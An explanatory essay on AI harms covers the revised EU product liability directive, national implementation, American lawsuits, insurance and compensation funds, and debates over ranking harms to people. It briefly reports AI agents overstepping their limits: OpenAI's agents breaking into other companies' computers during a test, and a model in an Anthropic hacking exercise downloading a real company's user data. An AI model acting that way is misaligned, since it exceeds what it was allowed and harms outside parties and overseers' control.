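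These results assume that the activities' risks are independent. When they are not, the regulator may be able to give only upper and lower limits for some standards. AI products often share an underlying model, so their risks are probably linked. A regulator that found a fault in one would have to investigate the others before it could set precise standards. Even so, a country could reasonably use strict liability to compensate victims and a regulator to tell other companies what precautions to take.

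### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old rules for products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A company that sells somebody else's software under its own name counts as the manufacturer.

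A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer that keeps updating its chatbot therefore remains responsible for what the updates do.

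Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They don't cover money that an agent loses by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses of its AI agent. The rules don't cover discrimination either, so a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects would have to rely on a different law.

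The most important exception for unforeseen harm is the state-of-knowledge defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market, or while the product was under its control. A company would therefore still owe compensation for a defect that a realistic test would have revealed, even if it never thought of the test. A developer might have been able to use the defence for emergent misalignment in 2024, but it would have great difficulty doing so today.

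This defence favours companies in the cases where strict liability would differ most from negligence. Its supporters say that without it, companies would hesitate to sell anything new. But if neither side could have known about a defect, the company is usually better able than an injured customer to absorb the loss or spread it across its prices.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes how far they had got with less than four months to go:

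| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries will be late to implement the directive. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so victims in a late country may have to rely on the old law or sue the state for the delay.

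Countries may also drop or narrow the state-of-knowledge defence, within limits. In a post updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Of these, Germany excludes genetically engineered products from the defence, and Hungary limits it for medicines. Finland has long done without the defence, and its draft law continues that policy. Someone harmed by a defect that nobody could have discovered could therefore be entitled to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

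Liability rules also leave a gap for harm during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither sold nor put into use. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers during a test. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that such incidents have revived interest in a separate law on AI liability. The European Commission proposed such a law in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

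The European Parliament argued about this in October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new law, which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted to cover testing and development. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. But the Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, and its fines go to the authorities rather than to the victim.

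### American lawsuits

The best-known American case is Raine v. OpenAI, which the parents of Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They claim strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that it caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions were filed against OpenAI that month.

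If the parents can prove their claims about the flagged messages, it will be hard to call the danger unforeseeable. The dispute is more likely to be about causation. American courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which means that nobody else's earlier conduct legally caused it, though courts make exceptions.

An earlier case tested whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no higher court has ruled on the question in her case. Kahn lists Character.AI's bankruptcy filing among the news of October 2026. Bankruptcy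 usually halts lawsuits and leaves victims to share what remains with other creditors, so even someone with a strong case may recover little.

AI agents have led to a different kind of claim. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported in September that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. Hugging Face chose not to sue, and its chief executive instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. That would not answer a strict liability claim, and it would only partly answer a negligence claim, because a claimant could still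 blame OpenAI for failing to isolate the test.

One recent lawsuit aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Those warnings could also help people who later sue for compensation, because a company whose chief executive predicted a disaster would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

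### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers base their prices on records of past claims. They have no such records for a new kind of AI failure.

Failures that affect many customers at once are even harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will claim, and the total will usually be close to $10 million. Now suppose that all the businesses use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every one of them lose $100,000. The average is still $10 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. If keeping that $1 billion available costs 8 per cent a year, the premium has to rise from about $1,000 to about $9,000 per business.

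Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Berkley's exclusion was worded broadly enough to apply to almost any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a clinic's policy contains one, a patient injured because of the clinic's AI scribe might win in court and still not get paid.

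Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover in 2025 for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The cover, offered through a company called Armilla, suits failures that somebody has already measured, such as a chatbot's rate of wrong answers, but protects much less against kinds of failure that nobody thought to assess.

### Compulsory cover and compensation funds

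Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance, as most already require of drivers. Victims could then claim from the insurer, which would have a reason to inspect the company's precautions. But the requirement is useless if no insurer will sell the cover, and a low limit on payouts would leave out the largest harms. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) combines compulsory insurance with extra damages. A company that caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe would also pay for the risk of that catastrophe. This would make companies pay for risks too large to insure, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

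The American nuclear industry shares the cost of large accidents. Under a 1957 law, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute. The total available is about $16 billion. AI companies could set up a similar pool, which would still pay if one member went bankrupt. However, careful members would help pay for harm caused by careless ones, and someone would have to decide who bears the losses above the limit.

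A compensation fund can pay victims without proof that anyone was at fault. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The vaccine is presumed to be the cause if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time. People with an unlisted injury have to prove the cause, so compensation is harder to get for injuries that nobody expected.

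The EU's new rules allow for funds of this kind. If nobody is liable, or the liable company is insolvent, a member state may compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without using public money. A country that keeps the state-of-knowledge defence could use such a scheme to pay the people the defence leaves without a remedy, but no country has to set one up. A flat levy on AI companies would give them little reason to be careful. A levy based on each company's record would be better, but officials can't set it fairly until they know which companies' products are hurting people.

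## Why harms to people are put first

Preventing harm is usually better than compensating for it, because compensation comes after the injury and many victims never get it. But nobody has time to investigate every possible effect of an AI system. Many guidelines therefore advise that, when effort is limited, an organisation should look for and deal with harm to individuals, groups and society before it deals with its own losses or pursues further benefits.

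Suppose a bank uses an AI program to assess loan applications and has one engineer free for a month. She could check whether the program wrongly refuses some applicants, fix an error that costs the bank money, or make the program faster. Under the rule that harms to people come first, she checks the refusals and leaves the costly error until next month. The rule sets the order of work, but it doesn't imply that every harm to a person outweighs every benefit.

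### The rule in practice

NIST divides potential harms into harms to people, to organisations and to ecosystems, such as the environment or the financial system. It suggests a higher initial priority for AI systems whose outputs affect people, directly or indirectly, than for systems that deal only with other computers. This is sensible, but it can give too low a priority to a system that turns out to affect people. Anthropic's hacking exercises might have started with a low priority because they were supposed to involve only computers and fictional targets, but in one of them a model downloaded data about a real company's users. NIST does acknowledge that systems that deal only with other computers can affect people indirectly, and it recommends reassessing them regularly.

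The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) contains the most explicit version of the rule. It applies to companies of every size but is not legally binding. A company that can't address all its effects on human rights at once should begin with those that are most severe or that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (how hard it is to restore the victims to their earlier position), but not on how likely the harm is. A company also can't offset the harm it does by doing good elsewhere.

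Under the principles, a company that finds it has caused harm it "has not foreseen or been able to prevent" should still help to put it right, which liability law often does not require.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which people it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer outside these groups doesn't have to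 do an assessment before ranking job applicants with AI, although the Act classes that use as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the duty to carry out these assessments begins on 2 December 2027, and the public can comment on a draft questionnaire until 15 January. The campaign group ECNL warns in *AI Omnibus* that companies are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the high-risk rules apply.

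*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a more detailed method for researchers who want EU funding. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and don't combine the ratings into one score (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). If a system posed a very high risk to one right and a low risk to nine others, the average on a scale from 1 to 4 would be 1.3, which would make the system look harmless.

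Rijo also quotes Mantelero's criticism that the data protection assessments many organisations already carry out give little coverage to other rights. Since July 2026, the AI Act has let organisations copy parts of those assessments into their Article 27 assessments. This saves work, but the new assessments may have the same weakness. Organisations can also complete an assessment and never return to it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that they track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and update the assessment whenever the model or its setting changes materially.

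### Arguments for the priority

The people an AI system harms are often not the people who gain from it, and many never agreed to the risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and change their answers. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, the median rating for users and the affected public was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. For companies that supply computing power and data, it was 2 for most risks. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments. A developer that takes extra care therefore bears the burden itself but mostly protects other people.

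These ratings are opinions, but they fit the incidents of 2026, in which outsiders suffered much of the harm. The argument is weaker for users who choose a product for its benefits, and bystanders can gain too, for example from cheaper goods. Nobody can knowingly accept a specific danger that nobody has thought of. A volunteer in a drug trial can still agree that something unexpected may happen, but nobody offered that choice to the family of the murder victim in Philadelphia.

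Some harms to people are also permanent, such as a patient's death, whereas investors can replace money that a company loses. Delay can make a reversible harm permanent. An official can restore a family's housing benefit in a day, but the family may not get back a home they lost while waiting. A company that deals with these harms first can still add a feature next year. Strictly, though, this argument supports putting irreversible losses first, whatever their cause. Some harms to people, such as an overcharge, are easy to undo, while a missed benefit can be permanent, as when a cure arrives too late.

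Many people also think that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit of the same size. In 1984 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. He may leave someone elsewhere without help, but he may not drive over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies either way. James Rachels had questioned this distinction in 1975 with a pair of cases in which letting someone die seems no better than killing him. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown when he could easily save him.

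Rachels's cases suggest that the distinction doesn't always matter, but don't prove that it never does. A bigger difficulty is that AI developers usually impose small risks on many people, which is unlike driving over one person. Almost everybody accepts vaccines that injure a few people and save many more, partly because everyone who takes the vaccine shares both the risk and the protection. The argument is strongest when a product endangers some people for the benefit of others.

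The most practical argument for putting harms to people first is that companies already have reasons to track benefits and their own losses. Companies can tell from sales whether customers like a product, and accountants notice missing money, but a stranger's injury may not appear in the company's accounts. Chincholikar and Chawla found that listed companies hardly ever mention specific AI incidents in their main filings. Putting people first corrects this imbalance, even if harms and benefits matter equally.

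Regulators often face the opposite pressure, toward caution. The public blames an official who approves a dangerous drug, but seldom hears about patients who died while a good drug waited for approval. The argument from incentives is therefore a stronger reason for companies to put harms first than for regulators to do so.

A company that profits from a system may underrate its harms, which is a reason not to let the company rank them alone. In comments on a draft of NIST's framework, the ACLU (2022), an American civil liberties group, argued that affected communities should help make decisions as well as give advice. It also wanted more guidance on whether to build a system at all.

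### The case against

A missed benefit can injure someone just as badly as a faulty product. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared two policies for self-driving cars: allowing them once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and waiting until they were nearly perfect. In their model, waiting never saved lives in the long run, and in some versions it led to more than half a million additional deaths. They assumed that the cars would keep improving after release and that people would keep using them after the first deaths. If those assumptions hold, regulators who concentrate on the deaths the cars cause will allow more deaths overall.

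In his work on precaution, Sunstein warned that people easily overlook the harms of delay. Requiring officials to look first for harm from AI may reinforce this bias.

An invented example separates the two views more precisely. A diagnostic program prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 20 through its mistakes. With a month's work, its engineers could either cut the deaths it causes from 20 to 12, or raise the deaths it prevents from 100 to 110. Someone who counts only total deaths would choose the second, because it saves ten people instead of eight. If a death that the program causes counts w times as much as one that it fails to prevent, the first option is better when

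8w > 10, or w > 1.25

Many people might accept a weight a little above one, but giving harm absolute priority is equivalent to giving it infinite weight. The engineers would have to prevent one death from a mistake before doing anything else, even if the same month's work could have saved a thousand patients in another way.

A strict priority could also stop development. If a product has a billion users and harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 1,000 people annually. A developer that had to eliminate every such harm first would never get to improve anything else. NIST agrees that trying to remove all risk can be counterproductive, because it wastes resources that would do more good elsewhere. Small companies may find even modest duties expensive. The German AI Association (2026) complains that the EU's implementation of the AI Act put disproportionate burdens on start-ups, and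 cites a Commission estimate that simpler rules could save up to €5 billion by 2029. Compliance does cost money, although the association has an interest in lighter rules and the estimate leaves out what people might lose from weaker protection.

Defenders of the priority can answer much of this. Dealing with a harm rarely means withdrawing the product. If the engineers find out which 20 patients the diagnostic program kills, they may discover that most have the same rare condition. They could then tell doctors not to use the program for patients with that condition, and the other patients would lose nothing.

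The law also takes benefits into account. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. They interpret the Act's approach as weighing the possible harm against the system's purpose, then the remaining risk against the costs of regulation.

The objection about lives saved is harder to answer, and defenders of the priority should concede most of it. Preventing a death from disease or a road accident belongs in the same class as preventing a death from a faulty program. Putting harms first is convincing when the "further benefits" are convenience, entertainment or profit, and companies are often weighing harms against benefits of that kind. When people could be seriously injured whether or not the system is released, the sensible rule is to give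 moderate extra weight to harm that the system causes, especially to people who gain nothing from it. Even if releasing the product is the right decision, the people it injures have a claim to compensation.

### Individuals, groups and society

An organisation that puts people first also has to decide how to look for harm to them. A complaint may reveal that one patient's record is wrong, but a harm to a group often appears only in a comparison. Suppose a program makes mistakes about 2 per cent of the 95,000 people in a majority and 20 per cent of the 5,000 in a minority:

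average error rate = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

A manager who sees only the 2.9 per cent has no reason to suspect that one group has ten times the error rate of the other.

Even a comparison between groups can fail if it uses the wrong measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's treatment costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would have raised Black patients' share of those the program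 automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The developers had apparently checked costs, which mattered to the organisations paying for care, but a check on patients' health would have exposed the problem. When the researchers had the program predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent, so helping the patients didn't require abandoning the program.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over more than ten years. They made many of the parents repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. From 2013, the tax authority scored applications for risk using a machine-learning program that counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

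The program was only partly to blame. Officials used it to help choose whom to investigate, and a harsh interpretation of the law then let them reclaim a family's whole allowance over a small mistake. But the case shows why officials need to check the effects on each group separately. Most parents received their benefits normally, so an average would have looked reassuring, and each accused family could easily believe it was the only one.

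Complaints and comparisons between groups can both fail to reveal harm to society. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of single incidents, and its makers acknowledge that this leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. If 50,000 companies each used AI to do the work of two junior clerks instead of hiring them, there would be 100,000 fewer jobs but no accident to report, and every program might have worked as intended. Even if someone reported each company's decision as an incident, each one might be rated "negligible".

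Economists would have to study employment, wages and careers across the whole country to measure the harm. Adding up those decisions would not be enough, because new jobs elsewhere might replace the old ones, or the loss might be worse than it looks because too few people gain the experience to become senior staff ten years later. The program isn't faulty, so fixing it wouldn't help. Retraining or unemployment benefits might help, but they are mostly up to governments.

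Gasiola and colleagues describe a related problem with probability. If one social media post has a tiny chance of harming a user, an analyst who rates each post separately will call the risk low, but one who considers a year of posts and all the users may call it high. Both probabilities can be correct, so the rating depends largely on which period and population the analyst chooses.

### Ranking three harms

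The order in which an organisation deals with harms depends on how it combines probability and severity. Suppose a city plans to let an AI agent answer residents' questions and handle benefit claims. Its staff list three possible harms and can work on only one at a time. All the figures in this example are invented, although American agencies use values near $10 million when deciding how much to spend on preventing a death.

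| Harm | Chance in a year | People affected | Cost to each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the wrong opening hours, and residents waste an hour | 100 per cent | 50,000 | $20 | $1,000,000 |
| The agent wrongly stops housing benefit, and families fall into debt | 10 per cent | 200 families | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| The agent tells a violent man his former wife's new address, and he kills her | 1 per cent | 1 | $10 million | $100,000 |

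If the city ranks the harms by expected loss, it should correct the opening hours first, then protect the benefits and finally the address. Ranking them by severity reverses this order, because the death is the gravest harm and nobody can undo it, the debts are serious but mostly repairable, and the wasted hours are trivial.

Expected loss does not show who bears the harm. By that measure, fifty thousand small annoyances outweigh a 1 per cent chance of a killing, even though each resident would hardly remember the wasted hour. The ranking also depends on the price put on a life, and the address would come first if that price were above $100 million.

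Ranking harms by severity alone leaves out probability. The killing would still come first if its chance were one in 100 million, and the city might spend a year addressing that risk while families went into debt. The UN principles also don't specify how to weigh scale against scope, so we can't use them to determine how many indebted families would be as bad as one death.

Neither order reflects how much effort a precaution takes. If someone can correct the opening hours in five minutes, the city should do it immediately, wherever it ranks.

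Gasiola and colleagues suggest a compromise they call a severity-first approach. A regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probabilities only for harms above it. If the city set the threshold at serious hardship, it would put the opening hours aside. It could then compare the remaining two by expected loss, which would put the housing benefit first. The approach saves effort because probabilities are often hard to estimate, but it can miss small harms that add up.

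They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the definitions that make its product look safe. For example, it might assign zero probability to any harm it has never observed. It would then have a reason to collect less data, and unforeseen harms would drop out of its ranking.

People can't rank harms they haven't thought of, but they can look first where harm would be most severe. The city's agent can see private addresses and stop payments, so staff should look for unexpected problems with those abilities before they test how politely it answers questions.

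### Catastrophic risks and present harms

People who think harm should come first disagree about which harms to prioritize. Some give priority to catastrophes that more capable AI might cause, including human extinction. Others want to deal first with discrimination, fraud and other harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

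The UN's severity test seems to favour the first group, because extinction would be as grave, widespread and irreversible as a harm can be. But a test that ignores probability would rank any imagined end of the world first, however far-fetched. The second group has better evidence, because researchers can study the people harmed by a biased program and test whether a remedy works. However, people can't wait for such evidence about a catastrophe that could happen only once.

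How likely such a catastrophe is therefore matters a great deal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI would affect the choice between addressing immediate and distant harms from AI, and could also strengthen the case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change instead of on AI.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts about both kinds of risk. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years if organisations continued as they were. With practical and cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent. These included weapons and cyberattacks as well as environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, so not all the dangers the experts considered catastrophic were sudden or futuristic.

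The survey is less useful for deciding which risk comes first. The five highest average severity scores were between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, practically a tie. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, among other things. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. The experts' personal concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among their top concerns but 20th by severity.

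Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. Critics of the focus on extinction often say that it distracts people from present harms, and the paper tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, or read no headlines. Those who read about existential risk thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. In one experiment, they also rated the impact of immediate harms slightly lower, but this effect did not appear in the next.

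*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that attention to immediate harms in public debate has not fallen, and has sometimes grown, alongside talk of existential risk. People can worry about both, but staff time and money are more limited. An engineer who spends the week testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon can't spend it checking loan decisions. Neither work shows how companies or governments divide these resources.

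The two causes share some precautions. Isolating tests from the internet, limiting what agents can reach and monitoring what they do would help against both a false police tip and a much more dangerous agent. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that smaller harms could accumulate until a society can no longer withstand a shock, so that work on present harms may reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

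Where the work on different kinds of risk doesn't overlap, a company would do better to give each kind its own staff and budget than to put every risk in one list. The biased loan program might never reach the top of a list ordered by severity, and a catastrophe that has not happened would always come last if the list were ordered by number of complaints.
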